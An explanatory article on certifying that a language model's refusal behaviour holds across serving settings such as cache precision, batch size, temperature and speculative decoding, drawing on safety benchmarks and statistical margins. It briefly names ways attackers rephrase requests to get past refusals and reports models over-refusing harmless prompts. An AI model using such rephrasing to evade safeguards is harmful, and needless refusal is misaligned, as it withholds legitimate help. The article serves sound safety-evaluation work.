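# Certifying a language model's safety across serving settings

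## What serving settings are and why one safety test may not cover them

A language model is a file of numerical weights that someone must run to get answers. A serving setting is one complete choice of how to run it: the chips, the software, the numerical precision, and whether each request is processed alone or alongside other people's. Developers usually test a model's safety at one serving setting and then offer the model to the public at others. Certifying safety across serving settings means giving evidence that the test result still holds at those other settings.

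Suppose a model passes a refusal test, which checks that it declines harmful requests. The testers ran it with 16-bit numbers, one request at a time, and at a temperature of zero (temperature controls the randomness of its word choice). The company then deploys the same weights with an 8-bit key-value cache, 32 requests per batch and a temperature of 0.7. Nobody has run the refusal test on this combination. The change may make no difference, but refusals do vary with settings in some models. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that 18–28% of prompts, depending on the model, drew a refusal on some runs and compliance on others as the random seed and temperature varied.

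There are too many serving settings to repeat the whole safety test at each one. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 152 (v1, local pilot)* counts 72 combinations from just five choices (two cache precisions, three batch sizes, prefix caching on or off, speculative decoding on or off, and three temperatures) for one model and one set of test prompts. Adding two kinds of GPU, each in groups of two or four, would make it 288. Sahil Kadadekar, an independent researcher, self-published the report in 2026, and the idea of a certificate that holds across serving settings comes largely from his series of reports.

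### The settings along a request's path

A request first reaches the serving software, a program such as vLLM or SGLang that schedules work on the chips. The software puts the user's words into a chat template, which uses fixed markers to show where each speaker's turn begins. It sometimes also adds a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. Changing the template or system prompt changes the text the model reads, so the effect can be large. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model flatly refused 38% of a set of harmless questions with its original system prompt and 14% without it.

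The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model processes the prompt in a phase called prefill. At every layer, the model computes a key and a value for each token, two lists of numbers that it uses to produce later tokens. The KV cache stores them so that the model does not have to recompute them. With prefix caching, the software also keeps the keys and values for the start of a prompt and reuses them for any later request that begins with the same tokens, such as when thousands of users share one system prompt. Chunked prefill splits a long prompt into pieces and processes them in between other users' work, so that one long prompt does not delay other users' requests.

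Batch size is the number of requests that the chips process together. Under continuous batching, the software adds a new request as soon as an old one finishes, without waiting for the rest of the batch. The other requests in the batch can therefore change between one token of an answer and the next.

Weight precision is the number of bits used to store each weight. Sixteen is common, and operators often use eight or fewer to save memory and time. KV-cache precision is a separate choice. In *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) explain that weight precision affects the keys and values the model computes, while the cache format determines how the server stores and loads them. An 8-bit cache typically uses FP8, a floating-point format with two main variants, E4M3, which is more precise, and E5M2, which has a wider range. Song and colleagues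 also note that one fleet of servers may run unquantized, FP8 and lower-bit copies of the same model at once, in which case users cannot tell from the model's name which precision produced an answer.

The model then writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score $z_i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities using the temperature $T$:

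$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how evenly probability is spread across the possible next tokens, with lower values concentrating it on the highest-scoring one. At $T=0$ the software always picks that token, which is called greedy decoding. Speculative decoding speeds up generation by having a small draft model propose several tokens ahead. The large model then checks them in a single pass and keeps the ones it accepts.

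The last serving setting is hardware. Different GPU types carry out the same operation differently. When several GPUs share a model, each computes part of a sum, and the group then combines the parts.

### How a rounding error becomes a different answer

Temperature and the system prompt can affect a model's answers for obvious reasons. Batch size, the number of requests processed together, would not matter if chips did exact arithmetic. But chips round their results, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions, and batch size can change that order.

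The common 16-bit format BF16 keeps seven bits of fraction. Near 1 it can therefore represent 1 and 1.0078125, and nothing in between. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1:

$$(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 \;\rightarrow\; 1.0078125$$
$$(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 \;\rightarrow\; 1$$

In the first line, the two small numbers add up to about 0.0043, which is more than half the gap, so the result rounds up. In the second line, each small number is added to the 1 separately and is lost to rounding because it is less than half the gap. FP32, a 32-bit format with 23 fraction bits, gives the same result in both orders.

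A model's forward pass consists largely of long sums of this sort. Researchers disagree about why their order varies. The explanation with better evidence for ordinary serving is that GPU routines split up a sum differently for different batch sizes, and the load on the server determines the batch size. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, and *LLM-42* (2026) both describe this effect of batch size. Yuan and colleagues instead attribute the variation to the timing of parallel threads on the GPU. Thinking Machines rejects that explanation, having found that a GPU returned identical bits each time it repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times. The batch explanation is also more convenient for a certifier, because an operator can record or control the batch size, although it changes from moment to moment on a busy server, whereas no description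 of a setting could determine the output if it depended on chance timing.

An error in the last bit usually has no visible effect because the most likely token leads by a wide margin, but it can change the output when two tokens are nearly tied. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, a model in one configuration gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another configuration, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose "have" instead. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the two answers then diverge. Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, but at the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, which are GPU routines whose result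 for one request does not depend on the rest of its batch, all 1,000 answers were the same.

Serving settings can change a model's text without changing its score much. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in BF16 under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the text diverged somewhere for over 90% of the problems, yet accuracy had a standard deviation of only about one percentage point across the 12 combinations. On AIME'24, which has just 30 problems and requires long reasoning, the standard deviation was about nine points. These mathematics results do not transfer directly to refusal. A refusal is usually clear from its first few words, so the prompts at risk are presumably the borderline ones, where the model is almost equally likely to start refusing or start answering. If the model favors refusal by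 a wide margin, it should still refuse despite considerable rounding differences.

### How testers score refusal

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) is one of four public prompt sets that recur in this work. It contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text only, and uses a classifier to label whether each answer carries out the behaviour. Its formal definition of an attack's success rate assumes greedy decoding, which fixes part of the serving setting. The paper also reports that the number of tokens the model may generate, which earlier papers had not standardised, could change success rates by up to 30% under older string-matching metrics.

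Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, pair 100 harmful requests with 100 benign ones on the same topics: a business plan for a fake charity, say, against an account of businesses that have misused donations. StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, introduced, has 313 forbidden questions and a stricter idea of failure. Its creators noticed that many answers which do not refuse are useless to an attacker, and so a judge model rates each answer for specificity and convincingness as well:

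$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

"Refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1, so a refusal and an incoherent answer both score zero. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) still uses this rubric, counting any score above zero as a failure and keeping 0.5 as a threshold for more serious ones. A model can fail at the lower threshold but pass at the higher one, so the threshold for a certificate has to be set before anyone looks at the results.

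The fourth set, XSTest, tests for the opposite fault: over-refusal, or declining harmless requests. Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), and 200 harmful ones for contrast. Without such a set, a serving change that made the model refuse everything would look like an improvement.

The judge can also introduce errors. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 300 prompts and answers. The best judge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, agreed with the experts 90.7% of the time, while simple string matching agreed only 56.0% of the time. The experts agreed with one another about 95% of the time. String matching fails in predictable ways. For example, when Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-4 how to dispose of a dead hamster, it began by saying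 it was sorry to hear about the hamster, and the matcher recorded a refusal. Such errors are especially harmful when comparing settings, because if rounding alters only the opening phrase of an answer, the label can change while the behaviour stays the same.

The comparison uses matched pairs, in which the same prompt is answered under two settings and scored by the same rule. When the two scores differ, the pair is a flip. If $b$ of $n$ prompts were safe at the tested setting but unsafe at the new one, and $c$ went the other way, the safe rate changes by $(c-b)/n$, which can be zero even if many prompts flipped. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, reports flips in both directions. Across 15 models, changes of batch condition turned 159 answers from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. Reporting only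 the net shift of 78 towards refusal would hide the 81 answers that became compliant. In a smaller study from the same paper, one reviewer reread 63 apparent flips and judged only 17 to be real changes of behaviour. The rest came from automatic scoring errors, such as mislabelling a reworded refusal. A single reviewer can also make mistakes, but the correction is large enough that raw flip counts should not be trusted without checking.

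### What a certificate is

A serving-state-independent certificate is a claim, backed by evidence, that a stated safety property holds at every serving setting on a given list, without a new safety test at each one. The list is called the envelope, and the setting at which testers ran the full evaluation is called the reference setting. The claim is usually a statistical limit, at some level of confidence, on how far a refusal rate may have moved. For example, Chimeraforge concludes from tests on three small models that an 8-bit KV cache does not change refusal of harmful prompts at any of the batch sizes, prefix-caching settings or temperatures tested. The claim does not cover speculative decoding because those runs never started.

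Such a certificate compares the model's behaviour in one setting with its behaviour in another. It is not a legal approval or proof that the model is safe. Röttger and colleagues found that an early Mistral model, run without a system prompt, fully refused only 23.5% of their harmful prompts; a deployment that reproduced this behaviour exactly would earn a perfect certificate. The certificate also inherits the limits of the reference test. Röttger and colleagues say that failing XSTest demonstrates a weakness, but doing well on it does not establish a general strength. A small sample can also miss rare changes. If a new setting changes the outcome for one prompt in a thousand, a test on 300 independent prompts will show no changes about three times in four.

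For the model with the 8-bit cache, the issuer first writes a claim that specifies the safety property, the settings covered, and how much change counts as immaterial. The issuer then separates settings that would leave the output unchanged if arithmetic were exact from those that alter the calculation itself. Where the issuer cannot rule out a change by argument, it measures the change using matched pairs. Because this deployment's cache, batch and temperature all differ from the reference, the issuer must also test whether they act differently together than separately. Only then can anyone decide which settings may skip a new safety test and which later changes, such as a software update or a new type of GPU, would require one.

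## Stating the claim and the argument that carries it from one setting to many

Let $C$ be the envelope of settings that the certificate covers, and let $R(c)$ be the unsafe rate at setting $c$: the probability that the model, run at that setting, gives an unsafe answer to a prompt drawn from a stated population. The claim is that this rate stays at or below a limit $L$ everywhere on the list:

$$R(c) \le L \quad \text{for every } c \in C$$

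Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that an unsafe rate depends on the model, how testers elicit answers, the scoring rule, the kind of attacker they assume and the sampling protocol. Changing any of the last four can change the unsafe rate even when the model's weights stay the same. The certificate therefore has to hold them fixed and let only the serving setting vary.

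The reference setting, $r$, needs an equally full description. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), a study of caching, argues that a benchmark score from a server with caching on depends partly on which requests the server handled earlier. It recommends that testers publish the serving engine and its version, the weight format and the cache settings along with the usual decoding parameters.

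Testers have run the full evaluation only at $r$. At any other setting, the unsafe rate equals the reference rate plus a difference:

$$R(c) = R(r) + [R(c) - R(r)]$$

If $U$ is an upper bound on the reference rate and $\delta$ is the largest increase that the certificate permits at any setting, it follows that

$$R(c) \le U + \delta \quad \text{for every } c \in C$$

and the claim holds whenever $U + \delta \le L$. The algebra is trivial, but it shows that the issuer needs two kinds of evidence. $U$ comes from the safety evaluation at the reference setting. $\delta$ comes from comparisons between settings, or from a proof that a setting changes nothing, and it has to cover every setting in the envelope, including combinations that nobody ran.

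Suppose a model gives no unsafe answers to 520 independent prompts. Kaur calculates that its unsafe rate is then below a bound $U$ of 0.57%, with 95% confidence. If the issuer allows a margin of three percentage points between settings, as Kadadekar does in his reports, the lowest limit the issuer can certify is 3.57%. Testing 2,100 prompts and getting only safe answers would lower $U$ to 0.14%, but the limit only to 3.14%. Confidence also falls, because the bound on the unsafe rate and the bound on the difference between settings must both hold, and two separate 95% bounds guarantee only 90% confidence that they do.

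### What the reference test has to establish

Kaur sets out three conditions for drawing conclusions about deployment from a safety test. One of them, statistical sufficiency, requires enough prompts to detect the harm. If the true unsafe rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no unsafe answers in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. With 520 prompts, that chance is 0.5% for a model that is unsafe 1% of the time and 59.4% for one that is unsafe 0.1% of the time.

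Kaur also asks how far a clean result should shift someone's belief between two hypotheses, an unsafe rate $p$ and a rate half as large. The clean result multiplies the odds on the higher rate by

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n$$

Shifting the odds tenfold towards the lower rate takes 458 prompts when $p$ is 1% and 46,049 when it is 0.01%. Public test sets are therefore large enough for common failures but far too small for rare ones. These figures assume independent prompts, but benchmark writers often produce many variants from one template. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their outcomes, a test provides about 29% as much information as the same number of independent prompts would.

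Distributional validity requires the test prompts to represent the requests the model will receive. Without some assumption linking the two, a test that finds no failures puts no upper bound on harm in deployment, because the model might fail only on requests that are rare in the test but common in use. Kaur compared two sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so this comparison does not measure how well the benchmarks represent real attacks.

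Structural generalization is the requirement that passing a test reflect something broader than the test's wordings. A model may have learned to refuse only particular phrasings, and an attacker could then get the same request past it by using the past tense, another language or a role-play.

All three conditions concern prompts, and a test could meet them at the reference setting without providing information about an 8-bit cache. But they also apply to the comparisons that support $\delta$. If testers compare two settings only on prompts that the model refuses by a wide margin, they will probably find no flips, even if the new setting changes many borderline answers.

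### Safe at every setting, or unchanged by one setting

"The model is safe at every setting" is easy to confuse with "an 8-bit cache makes no difference at any setting". Kadadekar's certificate makes the second kind of claim. In *Technical Report 152 (v1, local pilot): The Serving-State Safety Factorial*, he holds the other serving choices at some combination $s$, compares the 8-bit and 16-bit caches, and asks whether the difference depends on $s$. In terms of unsafe rates, the difference is

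$$\Delta(s) = R(\text{8-bit}, s) - R(\text{16-bit}, s)$$

One certificate can cover the cache at all these combinations if $\Delta$ is much the same across them. Otherwise, the certificate has to specify which combinations it covers.

A small $\Delta$ leaves open how unsafe the model was to begin with, and also what the other settings do. Imagine a model whose unsafe rate is 1% at temperature 0 and 20% at temperature 1, with either cache. The cache makes no difference at either temperature, so the second claim is true. Yet anyone who runs the model at temperature 1 gets an unsafe answer to one prompt in five. To reach the first claim, the issuer needs a longer sum, where $s_0$ is the reference combination of the other choices:

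$$R(\text{8-bit}, s) = R(\text{16-bit}, s_0) + [R(\text{16-bit}, s) - R(\text{16-bit}, s_0)] + \Delta(s)$$

The middle term is the effect of the other settings on the 16-bit model. Comparing caches cancels this effect, so the issuer has to measure it separately.

Kadadekar's rule throughout *Technical Report — Conclusive Synthesis, Phase 6* is that the evidence supports "no detectable effect under tested conditions" and never "FP8 is safe". The conditions include the E4M3 format, one version of vLLM and models of one to four billion parameters. These details matter because *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* reports a "conditional flip" rate of 30.3% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with an E5M2 cache.

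The distinction also explains an apparent conflict in Kadadekar's advice. His paper on batching, dated 25 May 2026, recommends testing refusal at the exact batch setting the operator will use. Banterhearts' *Phase 6 Decision Whitepaper* (2026), which his research programme issued three days later, tells operators they can enable an 8-bit cache at several batch sizes without retesting each configuration. The two are compatible if the whitepaper's advice covers only the difference the cache makes, but not if an operator takes it to mean that the model's refusals need no checking at a new batch size. In the batching paper, Kadadekar describes his paired evidence as stronger on comparative sensitivity than on absolute rates of unsafe output.

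### When two changes act together

Testing each change alone is not enough if the changes affect one another. Take a model with these unsafe rates:

| | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 16-bit cache | 1% | 1% |
| 8-bit cache | 1% | 9% |

Neither change alone affects the 1% rate measured with a 16-bit cache at temperature 0. Someone who tested each change separately would therefore predict a rate of 1% for the combination, but the true rate is 9%.

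The interaction is the difference between two differences. The 8-bit cache adds eight points at temperature 0.7 and none at temperature 0, so the interaction is eight points. In general, write $R_{00}$ for the rate with neither change, $R_{10}$ and $R_{01}$ for the rates with one change each, and $R_{11}$ for the rate with both:

$$I = (R_{11} - R_{01}) - (R_{10} - R_{00}) = R_{11} - R_{10} - R_{01} + R_{00}$$

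In *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, Walter and Belo (2023) use the same expression for trials in which some patients receive two treatments. As *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* shows, the result is the same whether we ask how temperature changes the effect of the cache or how the cache changes the effect of temperature.

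A simple calculation shows how this could happen in a language model. Suppose an answer can start with only two tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins compliance, and the refusal token's score is higher by $g$. At temperature 1, the probability of compliance is $1/(1+e^g)$, which is 1% when $g$ is 4.6. If rounding in the cache cuts $g$ to 2.3, a shift chosen to be large for illustration, the probability of compliance rises to 9%. At temperature 0, the software picks the refusal token in both cases, so a greedy test would not detect the change. Kadadekar includes temperature in his study for the same reason, because it affects how often a small numerical disturbance changes the sampled token.

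### Why a safety limit needs the additive scale

Whether an interaction exists can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose an 8-bit cache raises the unsafe rate from 1% to 2% at temperature 0 and from 10% to 20% at temperature 1. The cache doubles the rate at both temperatures, so there is no interaction on a ratio scale. But it adds one percentage point at temperature 0 and ten at temperature 1, so there is an interaction of nine percentage points on an additive scale.

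Walter and Belo define a third version based on odds, the chance of an event divided by the chance that it does not happen. On that scale, the same four rates give an interaction of 1.11, where 1 would mean none. They note that the absence of interaction on one scale implies its presence on another. The algebra shows when this is true for differences and ratios. Having no interaction on either scale requires

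$$(R_{10} - R_{00})(R_{01} - R_{00}) = 0$$

so at least one of the changes must have no effect on its own. Even the direction can differ, as *Annual Research Review*, an article on developmental disorders, observes. If the combined rate in this example were 15% instead of 20%, it would be four points higher than the sum of the separate effects predicts, and a quarter lower than their product predicts.

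A safety limit needs the additive scale because the limit is an absolute rate and the argument that carries it from one setting to another adds differences. Differences on this scale also correspond to numbers of unsafe answers. Over a million harmful requests, an increase from 1% to 2% means 10,000 more unsafe answers, while an increase from 10% to 20% means 100,000 more. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* makes the same argument for public health, where an additive interaction means more patients than the separate risks would predict.

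A ratio can make a tiny effect look large. Kadadekar's pooled odds ratio of 1.88 for the 8-bit cache reflects 87 flips in one direction and 46 in the other, a net change of 41 among 20,754 matched pairs, or about 0.2 percentage points. Ratios still have uses. *Annual Research Review* prefers a multiplicative model for understanding a mechanism whose factors act at successive stages, and a researcher studying why a cache format weakens refusals might do the same. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors Using Relative Risk Reduction* notes that guidelines suggest reporting both additive and multiplicative scales.

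The additive scale can also mislead in the opposite way. With a three-point margin, an unsafe rate could rise from 0.01% to 2%, a 200-fold increase, and still pass. For a severe harm, that is a reason to choose a much smaller margin. Switching to ratios would not solve the problem, because a limit that allowed rates to double would let a 10% rate rise to 20%.

### How margins accumulate

Changes that each pass an equivalence test can add up to one that would fail it. Suppose the unsafe rate is 1% at the reference setting, 3.5% after one software update and 6% after a second. Each update raises the rate by 2.5 points, so each passes a test with a three-point margin against the version before it, but the final rate is five points above the reference. Two such tests allow a total drift of up to six points, and ten allow up to 30. An operator can avoid this by comparing every new version with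 the original reference.

Margins also add up when several settings change at once. Write $d_i$ for the effect of change $i$ alone and $I_{ij}$ for the interaction between changes $i$ and $j$. Then

$$R(c) - R(r) = \sum_i d_i + \sum_{i<j} I_{ij} + \text{higher-order interactions}$$

A higher-order interaction involves three or more changes. For example, the interaction between cache and temperature might depend on batch size. Suppose an issuer has shown that each of four changes adds at most one point alone, and that each of their six pairwise interactions adds at most half a point. If all higher-order interactions are zero, the total is at most $4 \times 1 + 6 \times 0.5 = 7$ points. But four changes also have four three-way interactions and one four-way interaction. If each of these could add half a point, the total could reach 9.5 points.

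These are worst cases, and the real effects may be much smaller or cancel out, but the certificate can rule out only what the evidence rules out. To bring the total down from seven points to three, the issuer would have to shrink every margin by the same factor, to about 0.43 points for each single change and 0.21 for each interaction. The number of matched pairs needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the margin, so each test would need about 5.4 times as many pairs.

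For one planned deployment, it is therefore simpler to compare the complete combination directly with the reference, using a single three-point margin. Breaking the change into parts becomes more attractive as the envelope grows, because ten on-off choices produce 1,023 settings besides the reference but only ten single effects and 45 pairwise interactions. The issuer would need some reason to believe that the higher-order interactions are negligible, since it will not have measured them.

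### What to decide before testing

Kaur recommends that testers register their harm categories, detectable rates, sampling plan and decision criteria before any deployment decision. For a certificate across settings, the first choice is the safety property, including the unit of counting. Kaur gives the example of the model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported four prompts for which its scoring judged at least one answer more harmful than a fixed refusal. This is a rate per prompt, but users receive individual answers, and the rate per answer can't be calculated from the card. The two rates may be nearly the same at temperature 0 but can differ considerably at temperature 1, so a certificate that covers both temperatures has to specify which rate it limits.

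The issuer must also name the prompt population. An average over harmful requests, harmless requests and disguised attacks depends on how many of each the test includes, so a large number of harmless requests can make a serious change in the model's response to attacks look small. If the certificate is meant to protect against each kind of failure, it needs a separate limit for each.

Another choice is whether to average over settings or require every setting to pass. If 71 settings have an unsafe rate of 1% and one has a rate of 30%, the average is 1.4%. That average might describe harm across the service if traffic were evenly spread, but it understates the risk to customers whose requests all go to the bad setting. The formal claim covers every setting, so it requires the worst case. The worst case is harder to estimate, because the highest of 72 noisy estimates will tend to exceed the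 true maximum.

The margin should follow from the limit. If $L$ is 2% and the reference test gives a $U$ of 0.57%, only 1.43 points remain for differences between settings. Kadadekar instead takes a three-point margin from an earlier report and treats any smaller change in refusal as operationally unimportant. That may be reasonable for over-refusal, but on a service that receives a million harmful requests a month, three points would mean 30,000 more unsafe answers.

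Finally, the issuer chooses a one-sided or a two-sided test. Only an increase in the unsafe rate could push the model over the limit, which favours a one-sided test. With a two-sided test, such as Kadadekar's, the issuer would also withhold the certificate if a change made the model much safer. But a one-sided limit on unsafe answers needs a limit on over-refusal alongside it, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise pass.

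### Three verdicts and what they mean for retesting

Kadadekar's reports sort results into three verdicts. "No effect" means the change moves refusal by no more than three points, so one certificate can cover all the tested settings. "Located effect" means refusal changes only in a particular area, such as one model family or one type of prompt, and the other serving settings do not alter the size of the change. One certificate still covers all the settings, with a note about the exception. "Interaction" means another serving setting does alter the effect, so operators have to retest each configuration. His study of the 8-bit cache found a located effect, a slight increase in over-refusal among Qwen models.

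The verdicts are useful because they connect a statistical result to a decision, but the boundary between the first two is unclear. Kadadekar defines "no effect" as a change within three points. He later rejects "no effect" because the flips lean in one direction, even though the Qwen effect is smaller than one point and so fits his definition. It would be clearer to ask separately whether there is any detectable effect and whether it could exceed the margin. Only the second question affects the limit, but a detectable effect may still justify warning operators who use Qwen.

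The scheme also has no verdict for a test with too little data to decide. The issuer has not established $\delta$ from such a test, so the setting should stay outside the certificate until someone tests it further.

A verdict of "no interaction" applies only to the combinations that the study's design can test. Kadadekar changed one serving choice at a time from a central configuration and compared the two caches at each step. This can show whether the effect of the cache varies with batch size or with temperature, but not whether it varies when both change together. The whitepaper acknowledges that the study did not measure such joint effects, yet it extends the certificate to every combination of the tested batch sizes, prefix-caching settings and temperatures. Applying the certificate to a deployment with an 8-bit cache, 32 requests per batch and a temperature of 0.7 therefore assumes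 that the unmeasured interactions are small.

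## Settings that leave the output unchanged

The easiest way to cover a second setting is to show that it produces the same text as the reference setting for every prompt. Any score computed from that text is then identical too, so the difference $R(c) - R(r)$ is exactly zero and the issuer needs no safety test at the second setting.

Above temperature zero, a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the issuer has to compare probabilities instead. Write $P_c(y \mid x)$ for the probability that setting $c$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi(x)$ for the share of prompt $x$ in the population, and $u(x,y)$ for the probability that the scoring rule marks the answer unsafe. The unsafe rate is

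$$R(c) = \sum_x \pi(x) \sum_y P_c(y \mid x)\, u(x,y)$$

The serving setting appears only in $P_c$. If $P_c$ equals $P_r$, the two unsafe rates are equal for any mix of prompts and any scoring rule. Individual answers can still differ. If a model complies with a prompt 10% of the time, exactly one of two independent answers will comply 18% of the time, even with the same settings.

A settings change that leaves the output text identical preserves every property of that text, including ones nobody has tested. A measured comparison covers only what it measures, so comparing refusals gives no information about bias or bad medical advice. Identical text also preserves the rates of failures too rare to catch in a sample of practical size. Because each such change makes zero difference, ten of them can be combined without using any of the margin.

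Even when a setting such as cache sharing leaves the output unchanged, it can leak users' prompts. *KVGUARD* (Cheong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which an attacker could infer whether their requests shared cached data with another user's, and could use this to reconstruct prompts.

### Speculative decoding

Whether speculative decoding preserves the output distribution depends on how the software decides which of the draft model's tokens to keep. Let $q(x)$ be the draft model's probability for token $x$ and $p(x)$ that of the large model, called the target model, both after applying the temperature. The software draws a token from $q$ and accepts it with probability

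$$\min\left(1, \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right)$$

If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement from the positive part of $p - q$, rescaled to sum to one:

$$r(x) = \frac{\max(0,\, p(x) - q(x))}{\sum_z \max(0,\, p(z) - q(z))}$$

The output then follows $p$ exactly. The probability that the draft model proposes $x$ and the software accepts it is

$$q(x) \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right) = \min(p(x), q(x))$$

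The probability of a rejection is $1 - \sum_z \min(p(z), q(z))$. Since $p$ sums to one, this equals $\sum_z \max(0, p(z) - q(z))$, which is the denominator of $r$. The two cancel, so replacements add $\max(0, p(x) - q(x))$ to the probability of $x$. The total is

$$\min(p(x), q(x)) + \max(0,\, p(x) - q(x)) = p(x)$$

Suppose again that an answer can start with only a refusal token or a compliance token. The target model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the draft model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The draft model proposes refusal 60% of the time, and the software always accepts it. The draft model proposes compliance 40% of the time, and the software accepts a quarter of those proposals (0.1/0.4), or 10% of the total. The software rejects the remaining 30%. Only the refusal token has a positive $p - q$, so every replacement is a refusal. The output is therefore 90% refusal and 10% compliance,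 the same as the target model would produce alone.

The software keeps the proposed tokens up to the first rejection, replaces the rejected one and discards the rest. Each token therefore follows the target model's distribution given the text before it, and so does the whole answer. The draft model affects only the speed. Even a draft model that always proposed compliance would leave the compliance rate at 10%, so under this rule an operator can use one with no safety training. *Exact on Paper* (Rane, 2026) credits the guarantee to a 2022 paper by Leviathan, Kalman and Matias.

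Typical acceptance is a looser rule that keeps more of the draft model's tokens and lacks this guarantee. It accepts a token whenever the target model finds it plausible enough:

$$p(x) > \min\left(\varepsilon,\, \alpha e^{-H(p)}\right)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha$ are constants that the operator chooses, and $H(p)$ is the entropy of $p$, which is higher when the target model is less certain. The rule does not use the draft model's probability, so it does not correct for tokens that the draft model proposes too often. With $\varepsilon = 0.09$ and $\alpha = 0.3$, the threshold in the example is 0.09. Both tokens pass it, so the software accepts whichever one the draft model proposes. Compliance rises from 10% to 40%, and a draft model that always proposed compliance would raise it to 100%.

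The problem disappears at temperature zero, because the target model then puts all its probability on its top token and no other token can be accepted. A certificate based on a greedy comparison could therefore miss the problem entirely, so the issuer has to find out which acceptance rule the software uses.

Even the exact rule depends on the software computing the same $p$ as it would without a draft model. Rounding can differ when the software checks several tokens in one pass instead of processing them one at a time. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, a blog post by monishver11, describes a vLLM test that compares speculative with ordinary greedy output. The test passed on most hardware but failed intermittently on L4 GPUs, even with batch-invariant kernels switched on. Mismatches are common with ordinary kernels. Rane cites a 2025 paper in which vLLM's speculative output matched its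 ordinary output on 65.6% to 96.9% of prompts.

### Fixing the order of the sums

To make a model's forward pass batch-invariant, Thinking Machines had to keep the order of addition the same across batch sizes in normalization, matrix multiplication and attention, the three operations that sum across many numbers.

For normalization, each GPU core can compute one request's whole sum when the batch is large. When the batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so a fast kernel splits each sum between several cores and combines the parts, which changes the order of addition. The simplest fix is to leave those cores idle. A similar fix for matrix multiplication is to use one kernel configuration for every batch size. Thinking Machines measured a loss of about 20% in matrix multiplication speed from doing this.

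Attention is harder because it sums over all the earlier tokens, and a long conversation is too much work for one core. An ordinary kernel might divide 1,000 cached tokens into four parts of 250 to keep the chip busy, but with a different batch it might use two parts or eight. Thinking Machines fixed the size of the parts instead, so a kernel with parts of 256 tokens always divides the 1,000 into three parts of 256 and one of 232.

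The kernel must also treat cached and new tokens alike. Suppose it works in blocks of 32 tokens, and a prompt has 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones. Processing the two groups separately takes five blocks (three for the cached tokens and two for the new ones), while processing all 128 tokens without a cache takes four. The kernel would group its sums differently in the two cases, so prefix caching could change the output. Thinking Machines avoids this by writing the new keys and values into the cache before attention begins, so the kernel always reads one continuous sequence.

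Chunked prefill needs a change to the scheduler as well. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the example of two 6,000-token prompts, a chunk limit of 8,192 tokens and attention parts of 2,048. After the first prompt and one part of the second, the chunk has room for 144 more tokens. The normal scheduler would fill it with a piece of the next part, so where it cuts the second prompt would depend on the length of the first. SGLang's deterministic mode leaves the space empty and keeps the next part whole.

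SGLang can also produce identical text at temperatures above zero. It uses a seed supplied with the request to generate noise, adds the noise to each token's score, and picks the token with the highest result. The same prompt and seed then give the same answer in any batch, although the model still samples from its usual distribution across seeds.

Batch-invariant kernels alone do not guarantee unchanged output, because serving software also chooses kernels according to the batch. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detent* that two kernels can each be batch-invariant and still round the same sum differently. Only measurement shows which kernels agree. In one small Llama model, two versions of an attention kernel gave different values for 31 of 32 token probabilities. In a Qwen model, 18 configurations of another operation gave bit-for-bit the same results as the configuration that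 SGLang's deterministic mode uses. Their system, Detent, holds constant the few values through which the batch influences the choice of kernel.

*BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) keeps ordinary kernels but fixes the shape of the computation, so that a protected request always occupies the same position in a batch of the same size. Other users' requests can then vary without changing the answer to the protected request. However, the method does not guarantee equal answers at different batch sizes, so it could not support a certificate that covers batch sizes of both one and 32.

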